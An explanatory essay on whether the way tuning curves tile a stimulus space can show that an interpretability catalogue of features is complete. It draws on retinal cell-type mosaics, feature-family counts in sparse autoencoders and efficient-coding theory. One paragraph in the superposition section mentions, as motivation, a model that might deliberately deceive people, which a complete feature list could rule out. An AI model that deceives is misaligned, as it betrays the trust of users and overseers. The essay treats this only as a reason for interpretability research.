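# Expected tilings of stimulus space as a completeness test for interpretability

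## Tuning curves, features and what a complete family means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what an artificial neural network represents internally and how it gets from input to output. Much of this work consists of listing what parts of a network respond to. In an image classifier, for example, one neuron responds to curved lines and another to the heads of dogs. These lists don't show how much is missing from them.

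Neuroscience offers a possible completeness check. Groups of brain cells often divide up a quantity such as the orientation of an edge, so that each cell responds to its own part of the range and the group covers all of it. If a theory predicts the whole group, a gap among the cells found so far may mean that researchers have missed one. Whether the same reasoning works for artificial networks, including language models, depends on a few ideas from neuroscience and interpretability.

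### Tuning curves and tilings

Suppose a researcher shows a cat edges at many orientations and records from one cell in its primary visual cortex. The cell fires most at one orientation, and less as the edge turns further away from it. Plotting the cell's average firing rate against orientation gives its tuning curve, and the orientation at the peak is the cell's preferred orientation. *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) defines tuning curves using the average rate, which matters because a cell produces a somewhat different number of spikes each time the same edge appears.

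One tuning curve leaves an ambiguity. As Kriegeskorte and Wei point out in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), a cell may respond equally to two edges that lean away from its preferred orientation by the same amount in opposite directions, so its firing rate alone can't settle which of the two is present. A second cell with a different preferred orientation usually can. Hence the idea of a population code, in which the value of the stimulus lies in the pattern of responses across many units. ("Unit" here means whatever has the tuning curve: a biological neuron, an artificial one, or one of the learned directions described below.)

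In the standard model of such a code, every unit has the same bell-shaped curve, and the preferred values sit at even intervals along the stimulus space, meaning the set of values that the variable can take. Neuroscientists say that units like these tile the space, although the tiles usually overlap, unlike those on a bathroom floor. There is a compact formula for an even tiling in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016). Take one bell-shaped curve u(s), place copies of it at s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and require the copies to add up to roughly 1 everywhere:

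Σ u(s − n) ≈ 1

That sum, the units' total response at a given point, is one measure of coverage. Another is the number of units that respond there. A gap is a region where coverage drops well below what the expected tiling predicts.

Variables with two ends, such as contrast or speed, are harder to cover with tuning curves than circular ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that if the curves stop short of the ends, the most extreme stimuli elicit no response. The population's response then can't distinguish the lowest value from the highest, because it is silent for both.

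### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied much of this vocabulary to artificial networks in *Zoom In*. Their basic object is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents either in one neuron or in a weighted combination of several (a direction in the layer's activation space). Features that detect small variations of the same thing form a family. The essay's first example is a family of curve detectors that together tile all 360 degrees of orientation.

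Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the same image classifier, InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network uses overlapping combinations of neurons to represent more features than it has neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a model to squeeze five features through two dimensions and recover them on the other side. When the features were nearly always active, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, four of them fitted, as two pairs of opposites. At 90% all five did, arranged in a pentagon.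 The cost is interference. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so reading off one of five features also picks up a little of the others. If the features are rarely active together, though, interference is rare as well, and a nonlinear step can filter much of it out. (The pentagon looks like a tiling but isn't one. The five features had nothing to do with each other, and their even spacing comes from packing directions into a plane.)

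In a layer like that, going through the neurons one by one won't produce a list of the features. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained on the activations of the first. In its simplest version it takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer list of numbers, z = max(0, Ah + b). It then tries to rebuild h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

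Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and activity in z, so each h must be rebuilt from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction dᵢ, together with its activation zᵢ, is a latent. Researchers hope that the latents match the network's features. Whether or not they do, each latent has a tuning curve, as a neuron does, obtained by varying the stimulus and plotting zᵢ.

The hope is hard to check because nobody has the true list of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several latents. They also cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of those evaluations. The size of the dictionary is also something of a guess.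 If every feature had its own neuron, we could count features by counting neurons, but Elhage and colleagues point out that once features overlap, it isn't easy to know how many to look for.

They wanted the full list because it would help a great deal in showing that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone. One could go through all of the model's features and check that none of them supports such behaviour. A list of most of the features isn't enough to show this. Researchers have since become somewhat less interested in full decomposition as a goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has turned toward work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

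As of late 2026, researchers disagree about how tangled networks are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that InceptionV1's later layers looked incoherent because of architectural problems and weak tools, not superposition. In language models, the argument is mostly about the neurons in the MLP blocks, which alternate with the attention layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that every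 layer reads from and adds to. In a reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The dispute matters for a tiling check mostly because it affects which units to count. A family that looks incomplete among the latents may be complete among the neurons, or the reverse.

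### From an expected family to a missing member

A theory predicts a family of features and how its members should be spaced. If a search finds only some of them, the researcher infers that it missed the rest. This kind of inference worked in chemistry, where Mendeleev left blanks in his table for elements that nobody had yet isolated. Olah and colleagues imagined a similar "periodic table of visual features", on the condition that the same features turn up in every network. But a gap between prediction and findings can also mean that the theory is wrong, or that the network has no unit where the theory predicts one.

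A gap in coverage suggests that the search missed a value of the plotted variable. Excess overlap, where more units respond at a point than the theory predicts, is also a warning sign, and it may mean that the search missed a whole variable. Suppose the theory predicts eight orientation units and the search finds sixteen, with double the expected coverage at every angle. The SAE may have split each feature in two, or the units may form two families of eight that differ in a variable nobody has plotted. Kriegeskorte and Wei mention that many cells in the primary visual cortex of primates are selective for orientation, contrast and spatial frequency at once. A plot against orientation alone would not separate cells that differ only in the other two variables.

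### Eight units on a circle

A small example shows how much, or how little, a gap can mean. Take a variable that runs round a circle, such as wind direction, and eight units with preferred angles θᵢ at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Each responds as

rᵢ(θ) = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ))

The response is 1 at the preferred angle, about 0.71 at 45° to either side, and zero from 90° outward. At 0°, three units are active, and coverage, the sum of their responses, is about 2.41. Halfway between two preferred angles it is about 2.61, so coverage is nearly constant around the circle.

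Now delete the unit at 0°. Coverage there falls from 2.41 to 1.41, a drop that anyone plotting the total would notice. But it is still possible to decode the angle. Between −45° and 45°, the two neighbours respond with

r₊ = (cos θ + sin θ)/√2 and r₋ = (cos θ − sin θ)/√2

Their sum is √2 cos θ and their difference is √2 sin θ, which together determine θ exactly. Everywhere else on the circle, the two nearest units are still present.

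A readout not adjusted for the missing unit does worse. One common readout adds up the preferred directions, each weighted by its unit's response. With all eight units, it gives the right answer at every angle. With seven, it turns a true angle of 22.5° into about 39.6°, though it is still correct at 0°, even though the dip in coverage is deepest there. The remaining responses still contain the information, but recovering it requires knowing about the missing unit.

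Deleting a unit has a different effect when the curves are narrower. If each unit responds only within 22.5° of its preferred angle, the curves are 45° wide and just meet. Deleting the unit at 0° then leaves a 45° arc, an eighth of the circle, in which no unit responds. An observer could infer from the lack of response that the angle lies somewhere in that arc, but could not tell 10° from −10°. The information lost by deleting a unit therefore depends on how wide the curves are compared with the spacing between them.

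*Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) studied a more realistic version, with model neurons that change their firing rates to keep a fixed readout accurate. In a population of 20 neurons spread around a circle, knocking out some with similar preferred directions did little harm, because the nearest survivors fired more and shifted their tuning curves toward the missing directions. The survivors could not compensate for the loss of half the circle. With only four neurons, 90° apart, losing one left a large error around its preferred direction, and no change in the other three could have reduced it. The system that senses wind direction in crickets and cockroaches resembles the four-neuron model. When experimenters killed one of the wind-sensing cells in cockroaches, the others showed no significant change in firing.

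This may help in interpreting a gap. If a unit is absent and the rest of the population has had a chance to compensate, the tuning curves of its neighbours should shift toward the gap, at least in a population with spare units. If the unit exists but the researcher has not found it, the neighbours should sit where the regular tiling puts them. A gap between evenly spaced neighbours therefore looks more like an incomplete search. Barrett and colleagues did not test this prediction, which is an extrapolation from the model.

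### Two units that tile nothing

If responses can be negative, two units can encode every angle on the circle, one responding as cos θ and the other as sin θ. As θ goes round, the pair of responses traces out a circle without visiting any point twice, so each angle has its own pair of responses. Kriegeskorte and Wei use such a pair to introduce the geometry of population codes. Neither unit has a stretch of the circle to itself. Their summed response runs from −1.41 to 1.41 and is zero at 135° and 315°, where the pair encodes the angle as well as anywhere else. A researcher who expected eight tiles and found these two units might wrongly report that six were missing.

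The two codes are close relatives, too. Since cos(θ − θᵢ) = cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ, each of the eight tiles is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine units with the negative part cut off. Kriegeskorte and Wei make a more general point: rotating a population's response patterns can change its tuning curves beyond recognition and still leave all the information in place, including the Fisher information, a measure of local precision. (This assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction.)

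So a prediction of tiling needs some reason for the units to be local. One is that responses can't go below zero, although that alone only raises the number of units from two to four, one for each half of each wave. Another is a penalty on having many units active at once. The latents of a standard SAE are under both constraints, so there is some reason to expect them to tile a circle even where the network stores only a cosine and a sine. The tiling would then come from the SAE, and a gap in it would be a property of the SAE's dictionary rather than the network.

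### Three meanings of "complete"

"Complete" can mean two different things. A complete list of units contains every member of the family. Complete information about a variable means that the known units fix its value across the whole range. The seven broad units carry complete information about the angle even though the list is one short. A list can also be complete when the information is not. If a network has only seven narrow units and a researcher finds all seven, nothing is missing from the list, but the network itself doesn't distinguish the angles in one eighth of the circle.

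A tiling can't show whether the list of variables is complete, although excess overlap occasionally hints at a missing one. A network with all eight orientation units may also represent colour, or something that no one has thought to test. Olah and colleagues found such a case in InceptionV1, where a family of units responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, apparently as a cue to the boundaries of objects. Nobody had predicted these high-low frequency detectors, and they confused the researchers at first. A flawless tiling of curve orientations would not have revealed them, because researchers can only check the tiling of a variable they have already thought of.

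## Cell types in the retina

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Tiling works unusually well as a test there because the stimulus space is the sheet itself. Each cell responds to light on one small patch of the retina, so researchers know that position on the retina is the variable to plot. This space has two dimensions and edges that are visible under a microscope, and researchers can often tell which patch a cell covers from its shape alone.

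Signals pass through three main stages on their way to the brain. Photoreceptors (rods for dim light, cones for daylight) detect light and send signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Amacrine cells adjust the signals passing from bipolar cells to ganglion cells. Bipolar and ganglion cells come in many types. Some respond when light gets brighter (On cells) and others when it gets dimmer (Off cells), and some ganglion cells respond to motion in one direction. A complete account of the retina must therefore include every type and every cell of each type.

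### Why each type should cover the retina once

If the retina had no upward-motion cells in one patch, the brain would receive no signal about upward motion there. *Retinal self-organization* (2023) explains even spacing in this way: when cells of the same type are regularly spaced, they leave no holes in what the animal perceives. That is a reason to cover every point at least once. The reason not to cover it many times is economy, since a second cell of the same type in the same place would mostly repeat the first. (Efficient coding, the theory that neural populations carry as much useful information as a limited number of cells and spikes allows, makes this argument precise.)

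Cone bipolar cells come close to the ideal. According to Reese (2018), in *Axon Terminal Arbors of Retinal Horizontal Cells Lose Control*, the cells of each type extend their dendrites, the branches that collect signals, until they reach the margins of their neighbours, so on average one cell of each type covers each point. A cone usually connects to one cell of each type, though a cone on a border may connect to two.

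Each type forms its own layer of tiles, and a dozen or more of these layers share the same tissue. Because each type tiles separately, a researcher can sort cells into types by a property other than tiling, such as shape, and then plot each type on its own to check for gaps and excess overlap.

### Measuring coverage and spacing

The usual measure of overlap is the coverage factor, which is the density of a type multiplied by the area of one cell's field:

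coverage factor = D × A

With 400 cells per square millimetre and fields of 0.0025 mm², the coverage factor is 1. At 800 cells per square millimetre it is 2, which could mean either one type with overlapping fields or two types that each cover the retina once.

Greene, Kim and Seung (2016), in *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off Pathways*, used a slightly different version. They drew an outline around each cell's branches, added up the areas inside the outlines, and divided by the area of their union. The union excludes holes, so an incomplete search for cells has little effect on the estimate of overlap. However, the result can never fall below 1, so it can reveal excess overlap but not gaps. Removing a third of the cells from a perfect tiling lowers density times area to 0.67 but leaves the outline version at 1.

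Other statistics use only the positions of the cell bodies. One is the regularity index, the average distance from each cell to its nearest neighbour divided by the standard deviation of those distances. For points scattered at random, the index is √(π/(4 − π)), or about 1.9, at any density. More even spacing gives a higher value, and on a perfect grid the standard deviation is zero and the index is infinite.

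Another test is the density recovery profile, which plots the density of cells against distance from a cell. The researcher draws rings around each cell, measures the density of other cells in each ring, and averages over all the cells. A random scatter gives a flat line at the overall density. In a mosaic, the line starts near zero and then climbs, because cells of the same type are spaced apart. The width of the dip gives the size of the exclusion zone around each cell. *Spatial distribution and functional integration of displaced retinal ganglion cells* (2025) marked 281 candidate cells of a ganglion cell type called M2 in a mouse retina. Their profile had an exclusion zone with an effective radius of 65.8 micrometres, which supported the view that the candidates were a single type.

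The dip in the profile is shallower for a mixture of types. If two types are equally common and are positioned independently, the area close to any given cell contains no others of its own type but has the other type at its normal density. The profile therefore dips only to half the overall density. With three such types, it dips to two thirds. The depth of the dip is thus a clue to how many types a researcher has merged.

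The two statistics also respond differently when a search misses cells at random. The regularity index falls toward 1.9 because many cells have lost their true nearest neighbour. The density recovery profile keeps its shape when measured as a share of the overall density. It can therefore show that a type is pure even when half of its cells are missing from the map, but it can't be used to detect that they are missing.

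### Too many type 5 cells

The test's clearest success concerns a group of mouse On bipolar cells that anatomists originally classed as a single type, type 5. Wässle and colleagues (2009) studied a strain of mice in which these cells glow green. According to Greene and colleagues, Wässle's group suspected that the strain labelled two types, because the glowing cells were so dense and because other researchers had already distinguished two types in the rat. But Wässle's group could not find a molecule that distinguished the two in mice.

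Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues (2013), in *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina*, used wiring instead to tell cell types apart. They imaged a block of mouse retina in very thin slices with an electron microscope, and more than 224 students helped trace the cells through the images. This gave them a map of 950 neurons, and of every contact between them, in an area of 114 by 80 micrometres. The type 5 cells differed in which ganglion cells they touched. Twenty-two had more contact with one ganglion cell type than with another, and together they formed a reasonably complete tiling. Another 37 had more contact with the second ganglion cell type. These 37 overlapped heavily and their positions showed no mosaic, so the researchers concluded that the group was probably a mixture of types, although they found nothing in the wiring that would divide it.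 Ten more cells had too little contact with either ganglion cell type to be classified.

The 37 cells should include at least one more type, a prediction like those that chemists made about undiscovered elements from the periodic table. If two types shared the 37 cells equally, each would have 18 or 19, not far from the 22 in the group that already tiled.

Greene and colleagues found the division three years later in a different retina. They reconstructed 271 On bipolar cells and measured how each cell's surface was distributed across the depth of the inner plexiform layer, where bipolar cells contact ganglion cells. Type 5 cells all branch at similar depths, but one group branches slightly deeper, and the others differ in the thickness of the layer they occupy. The three groups, BC5i, BC5t and BC5o, each covered the retina with little overlap. When Greene and colleagues divided the cells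 into only two groups, many cells in the same group still overlapped. The group that Helmstaedter and colleagues had found to be pure matched BC5i almost exactly, and the group they had found to be mixed consisted of BC5t and BC5o. Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity map of bipolar cells and photoreceptors in the mouse retina*, plotted mosaics for the same three types in Helmstaedter's original data.

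Greene and colleagues' tiling evidence was fairly independent of their clustering at first, because they grouped cells by individual anatomy without using their positions. They then swapped a few cells between types to remove the remaining collisions. Helmstaedter and colleagues had likewise left one borderline cell out of their pure group because it would have overlapped the others. These adjustments were small, and Greene's main results were much the same without the swaps. But a tiling is weaker evidence that a type is real if it helped decide which cells belong to that type.

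Gene expression provided a check independent of position. Shekhar, Lapan and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Classification of Retinal Bipolar Neurons by Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, measured which genes were active in about 25,000 bipolar cells and used an algorithm to group them. They found four type 5 clusters. One of them, BC5D, had wide, thin branches like those of the XBC, a rare type that Helmstaedter and colleagues had found at the same depth and counted separately. The clusters therefore agreed with the reconstructions, which had also shown three types plus the XBC. The green mice carried markers of two clusters, BC5A and BC5D. Wässle's guess of two types was right for that strain, which didn't label the others.

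### The type that left no hole

Greene and colleagues wrote that the catalogue of mouse bipolar types, with 13 cone types and one rod type, was "likely complete". They assumed that every type tiles the retina with little overlap, and that there are no very large bipolar cells, which would be so sparse that a small sample might contain none. If both assumptions hold, a patch in which every type tiles once has no unexplained cells.

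Shekhar and colleagues found 15 types later that year. The extra type, BC1B, was neither large nor especially rare. Its cells start out shaped like other bipolar cells, with one process extending up toward the photoreceptors and another extending down. Most of them then lose the upper process and move in among the amacrine cells. Of the cells that Shekhar and colleagues tracked, 3% had lost the upper process when the mice were six days old, and more than 80% had lost it by day 17. Earlier anatomists may well have classified these cells as amacrine cells. *Classification of Mouse Retinal Bipolar Cells* (Tsukamoto and Omi, 2017) later described the type using electron microscopy and also counted 15 types.

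Cells placed on the wrong list leave no gaps in the tilings of the types on the right one. BC1A, the ordinary-looking relative of BC1B, can cover the retina whether or not anyone knows about BC1B. The check can find a missing cell within a type or two types merged into one, but it cannot find a type whose cells are all missing, because that type has no tiling in which a gap could appear.

Greene and colleagues noted that the tilings of types 1 and 2 overlapped more than the others, a possible hint of a third type. They judged the excess too small to make up another full tiling, so any third type mixed in with these two would have to be sparse. One guess is that the excess is connected with BC1B.

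The mosaic test remained useful after gene expression overtook it as a way to identify cell types. Shekhar's main algorithm put types 8 and 9 in one cluster, but a second algorithm separated them. The gene Cpne9 was active in only one of the two groups. Shekhar and colleagues stained whole retinas for it and found that the labeled cells were evenly spaced, as cells of a single type should be.

### Overlap from a hidden variable

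Mice have four types of ganglion cell that respond to motion when light turns on or off, each with its own preferred direction. Their branching looks much alike. Someone who sorted cells by shape alone would group all four types together and find several cells over each point. The excess would come from preferred direction, a variable that shape doesn't reveal.

Kim, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*, looked for similar cells in macaques, where decades of recording had found none. They injected a dye into the brain areas that receive signals from the retina, let it travel back along the nerve fibres, and used bright light to make it spread through each labelled cell. One type had the expected shape. Its coverage factor was 1.3, which fits a single type, since four types with that coverage would give about 5 when pooled. Recordings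 from 26 of the cells showed that they respond selectively to direction. Cells close together in one retina tended to prefer similar directions, as they should if there is only one mosaic.

Kim and colleagues saw another group of cells in the same retinas, the recursive monostratified cells, whose branches overlap heavily at a single depth. They counted these as at least three types, though they had not recorded what stimuli any of the cells respond to. If the usual reasoning holds, recordings should eventually show at least three kinds of response.

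### A budget for ganglion cells

Overlap can't reveal a type that is missing altogether, but a count of cells can. If each type covers the retina a known number of times, the size of its cells fixes its density, because D is the coverage factor divided by A. A type with fields 200 micrometres across needs only about 32 cells per square millimetre to cover the retina once. Add up the densities of all known types, compare the sum with the total density of ganglion cells, and the shortfall is the part that nobody has classified. (The share of variance that a sparse autoencoder explains is a comparable budget for an artificial network.)

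Common laboratory mice have about 3,000 ganglion cells per square millimetre of retina, and 40,000 to 60,000 in the whole retina, according to *Retinal Ganglion Cells* (2022). A sparse type can therefore be about 1% of the population, and a survey of a few dozen cells will probably miss it.

Larger surveys quickly raised the number of known types. *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse* (Baden, Berens et al., 2016) starts from the premise that each type tiles the retina. Baden and colleagues recorded many cells at once with a calcium-sensitive dye and used an algorithm to sort the responses of more than 11,000 cells. They found well over 30 functional types, whereas anatomical estimates had ranged from 15 to 20.

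*Digital museum of retinal ganglion cells with dense anatomy and physiology* (Bae et al., 2018) combined the two approaches by mapping both the shapes and the responses of almost 400 ganglion cells in one patch of retina. Many ganglion cells overlap their neighbours, so strict tiling was too demanding a rule. Bae and colleagues tested a looser one called density conservation, which requires the branches of all the cells of one type, taken together, to have roughly the same density everywhere. Two cells may overlap as long as their branches are sparse where they do. This is the two-dimensional version of requiring a row of bell-shaped curves to add up to 1. Eyewire, the online project whose volunteers helped to trace the cells, describes how the researchers used the rule to guide their classification, splitting the cells into six large groups and then into 47 clusters. The rule is useful for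 sorting cells, but because it helped to define the 47 clusters, it provides less independent evidence that they are right.

*Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells using function, morphology, and gene expression* (Goetz et al., 2022) comes closest to a full budget for the mouse. Its 42 types, defined by responses, shape and gene expression together, make up 89% of all ganglion cells. This budget limits the number of missing cells much better than the number of missing types. If the missing types are as common as the known ones, which average about 2% each, there are roughly five of them. That would bring the total to 47, the same as Bae's count, but the match may be luck. Types that escape notice longest tend to be rare, and if each makes up 0.5 to 1.5% of cells, the range for the sparse types in macaques, the remaining 11% could contain 7 to 22 types. Some of the unclassified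 cells may also belong to known types.

The test also needs an accurate total. Totals for laboratory mice usually range from 40,000 to 60,000, a spread wider than the 11% shortfall, so comparing type densities from one animal with a total from another could create a gap or hide one. Taking both from the same piece of tissue is safer.

The same calculation gives a firmer answer in macaques. Researchers had found more than 40 ganglion cell types in mice but many fewer in primates, so Kim and colleagues asked whether the primate list was badly incomplete or the species really differed. Their 19 types account for about 97% of ganglion cells in the part of the retina they studied. Five common types make up about 80%, and the other 14 are sparse. The remaining 3% leaves room for two to six more types about as rare as the known sparse ones, so the difference between the species seems mostly real.

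### Holes in the map

A hole in one type's tiling is easier to interpret than a shortfall in a budget because it has a location. For example, Helmstaedter and colleagues traced only cells whose bodies lay inside their patch, and their maps of ganglion cell types had gaps. Some ganglion cells have bodies outside such a patch but extend long branches into it. When Greene and colleagues included such cells in their own dataset, the two ganglion cell types they needed covered the central region completely. The extra coverage also let them assign every type 5 cell to one of Helmstaedter's two groups. They attributed the holes in their bipolar tilings to cells missed in reconstruction too.

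Electrode recordings produce holes for a different reason. An electrode array picks up spikes from cells near its contacts, and software sorts the spikes by cell. The software can miss a cell whose spikes are weak or confuse it with a neighbour. Physiologists map the area of the image that each recorded cell responds to (its receptive field), group the cells by response, and plot one type at a time. If the plot shows a regular mosaic with a hole about the size of one receptive field, the recording most likely missed a cell there. The researcher then knows roughly where the missing cell is, how large its receptive field should be, and what it should respond to.

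The cell may also have died, and its neighbours can provide a clue, as in Barrett's model. If dendrites grow until they meet, as Reese describes, a cell missing from early on should leave enlarged neighbours and hardly any hole. None of this helps if the array misses a whole type, because then there is no mosaic to inspect. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* describes unbiased sampling of individual cells over a large area as the crucial requirement for counting types.

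### Types that break the rule

Rod bipolar cells are the simplest exception. Shekhar and colleagues found only one cluster of them, although Reese puts their coverage factor at 2 to 3, which would imply two or three types if each type had single coverage. Heavy overlap is therefore a reason to look for a second property that separates the cells, as Greene and colleagues did with type 5, but it is not enough on its own to establish a new type.

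Starburst amacrine cells, which help to compute the direction of motion, have branches that extend much farther than the distance between cell bodies. Many cells therefore cover each point, and losing one barely changes the coverage, so Greene and colleagues had to measure completeness another way. They had already reconstructed 35 On starburst cells in a square patch 200 micrometres on a side. A separate, exhaustive search of the patch found six more, which meant the original search had found 85%. This method requires no theory of tiling, only a small area that has been fully searched.

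Some cell types vary in density across the retina, so a budget that balances in the centre may not balance near the edge. Budoff and Poleg-Polsky (2025) mapped all the known mouse ganglion cell subtypes across the retina in *A Complete Spatial Map of Mouse Retinal Ganglion Cells*, and found that two thirds were evenly distributed. The rest need not leave gaps, because a type can keep its coverage constant by having larger fields where its cells are sparser. Greene's bipolar cells and Bae's ganglion cells each came from a single patch, and Greene and colleagues say they can't rule out other types elsewhere.

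## Orientation and sound direction: what efficient coding predicts

Efficient coding predicts that in other populations, as in some retinal cell types, tuning should be wider where cells are sparser. Unlike in those retinal cells, the reason is that some stimuli are more common than others. Edges in photographs are more often vertical or horizontal than oblique, and many cells in the visual cortex prefer vertical or horizontal edges. Someone who checked a list of units for gaps and expected evenly spaced preferences would report missing oblique cells that never existed.

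Efficient coding theory can predict how uneven the spacing should be, but the prediction depends on the population's goal, and for some goals the best code has no tiles.

### Fisher information

Fisher information is the usual measure of how precisely a population represents a stimulus. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2018), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, define it as

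I(s) = −Σ p(r|s) ∂²/∂s² log p(r|s)

Here s is the stimulus, r is a pattern of responses across the population, and the sum runs over all possible patterns. The value is large when a small change in s makes a big difference to which patterns are likely. If the cells fire independently and their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, the formula becomes

I(s) = Σ hₙ′(s)² / hₙ(s)

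where hₙ is the tuning curve of cell n and hₙ′ is its slope. Each cell contributes its squared slope divided by its noise. A cell that fires 10 spikes per second, and whose rate changes by 2 spikes per second for each degree, contributes 4/10, or 0.4. At the peak of its tuning curve the slope is zero, so it contributes nothing. A cell is therefore a poor guide to small changes around its own preferred value.

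Fisher information also limits discrimination. The smallest difference an observer can reliably detect is at best proportional to 1/√I, so four times the information halves the lowest possible threshold.

### Warping an even tiling

Ganguli and Simoncelli start with the usual even tiling, Σ h(s − n) ≈ 1, and assume that the tuning curves' contributions to Fisher information also sum to a constant, I₀. For Gaussian curves with a standard deviation of 0.55 times the spacing, both sums are nearly constant.

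Now pack the cells d times as densely, squeeze each curve by the same factor, and multiply its height by a gain g:

hₙ(s) = g h(ds − n)

Every slope becomes gd times as steep, so the squared slopes grow by g²d². The noise grows only by g. Dividing one by the other gives

I = d² g I₀

Doubling the density of cells makes each tuning curve half as wide and twice as steep. The number of cells responding at each point stays the same, but the information quadruples because the curves are steeper. Doubling the firing rates only doubles the information.

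The last step is to let density and gain vary with the stimulus. Let d(s) be the number of cells per degree, and let D(s) be its running total, which counts the cells with preferred values up to s. Putting D(s) in place of s squeezes the tiling where d is large and stretches it where d is small:

hₙ(s) = g(sₙ) h(D(s) − n)

where sₙ is the preferred value of cell n. If the gain changes little over the width of one tuning curve, then

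I(s) ≈ d(s)² g(s) I₀

Warping moves the tiles but opens no gaps between them. Where cells are sparse, their tuning curves are wide, so the curves still add up to about 1 before scaling by the gain. An auditor would therefore find an uneven histogram of preferred values but a flat summed response, provided that the gain was constant.

### Two goals, two spacings

The population has a limited budget of N cells and an average total of R spikes per second. If p(s) is the probability of stimulus s, these limits are

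∫ d(s) ds = N and ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R

One possible goal is to carry as much information about the stimulus as possible, which Ganguli and Simoncelli call infomax. When noise is low, this comes down to maximising the average of log I(s), or ∫ p log(d²g) ds. At the optimum, an extra cell must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a cell would improve the code. The benefit at s is 2p/d, so d must be proportional to p. An increase in gain brings a benefit of p/g at a cost of p, so g must be the same everywhere:

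d(s) = N p(s), g(s) = R, I(s) ∝ p(s)²

Each cell ends up with an equal share of the probability.

Another goal is to discriminate between similar stimuli as well as possible, by minimising the average squared threshold, ∫ p/(d²g) ds. Ganguli and Simoncelli call this discrimax. The same reasoning requires p/(d³g) to be constant, and 1/(d²g²) as well. The second condition makes g proportional to 1/d, and the first then makes d² proportional to p:

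d(s) ∝ √p(s), g(s) ∝ 1/√p(s), I(s) ∝ √p(s)

Suppose that vertical edges are twice as common as oblique ones. The two goals then predict these ratios of the value at vertical to the value at oblique:

| Quantity | Infomax | Discrimax |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per degree | 2 | 1.41 |
| Tuning width | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Peak firing rate | 1 | 0.71 |
| Summed response | 1 | 0.71 |
| Fisher information | 4 | 1.41 |
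| Discrimination threshold | 0.5 | 0.84 |

Discrimax predicts that the summed response dips by almost 30% at the most common orientations. An auditor who expected flat coverage could mistake this dip for a gap.

The choice of goal also changes how many cells seem to be missing. Suppose half the orientations are twice as common as the other half, and a search finds 70 cells that prefer the common half and 50 that prefer the rare half. Under discrimax, the list looks complete. Under infomax, there should be 100 cells in the common half for the 50 in the rare half, so 30 common-orientation cells seem to be missing. Under an even tiling, 20 rare-orientation cells seem to be missing.

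Other goals lead to other spacings. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, consider populations that sort stimuli into categories. Efficient coding then predicts the best discrimination near category boundaries. A network that had to tell left-leaning edges from right-leaning ones should thus be most precise around vertical, even if vertical edges were rare. *Bayesian efficient coding* treats infomax as a special case of a broader theory, in which the penalties assigned to different errors can greatly change the best code.

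Ganguli and Simoncelli's solution also covers only one variable at a time. If orientation and spatial frequency were statistically independent, you could calculate a density for each and combine them. When variables depend on each other, as they may in natural images, extending the theory is not straightforward.

### Edges in photographs, cells and people

Ganguli and Simoncelli tested their predictions on five variables in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*. For orientation, they measured how often each angle occurs in 816 photographs of natural and man-made scenes. From these frequencies, infomax closely predicted the shape of human discrimination thresholds, and it also fitted the preferred orientations of 79 cells in macaque primary visual cortex.

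Those 79 cells all responded to stimuli at the centre of gaze. In the same monkeys, the preferences of cells that responded to stimuli further out were spread almost evenly across orientations. In a much larger sample of 2,598 cells from cats, more cells preferred vertical and horizontal than other orientations, but the excess was much smaller than predicted. Tuning was narrower at horizontal, as predicted, but not at vertical. The cats' cells covered a wide range of positions in the visual field, which may have diluted the effect. At least for orientation, human perception supports the prediction better than the cell counts do.

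The other four variables were the frequency of a sound, how fast its loudness fluctuates, the spatial frequency of an image and the speed of motion. Infomax accounted for between 40% and 69% of the variance in tuning width, depending on the variable, and discrimax for between 32% and 56%. Peak firing rates varied a lot from cell to cell but had no systematic relation to preferred value in the populations tested, which also favours infomax. Both models fitted the numbers of cells less well. A statistical test rejected the infomax density for three of the four variables and the discrimax density for all four.

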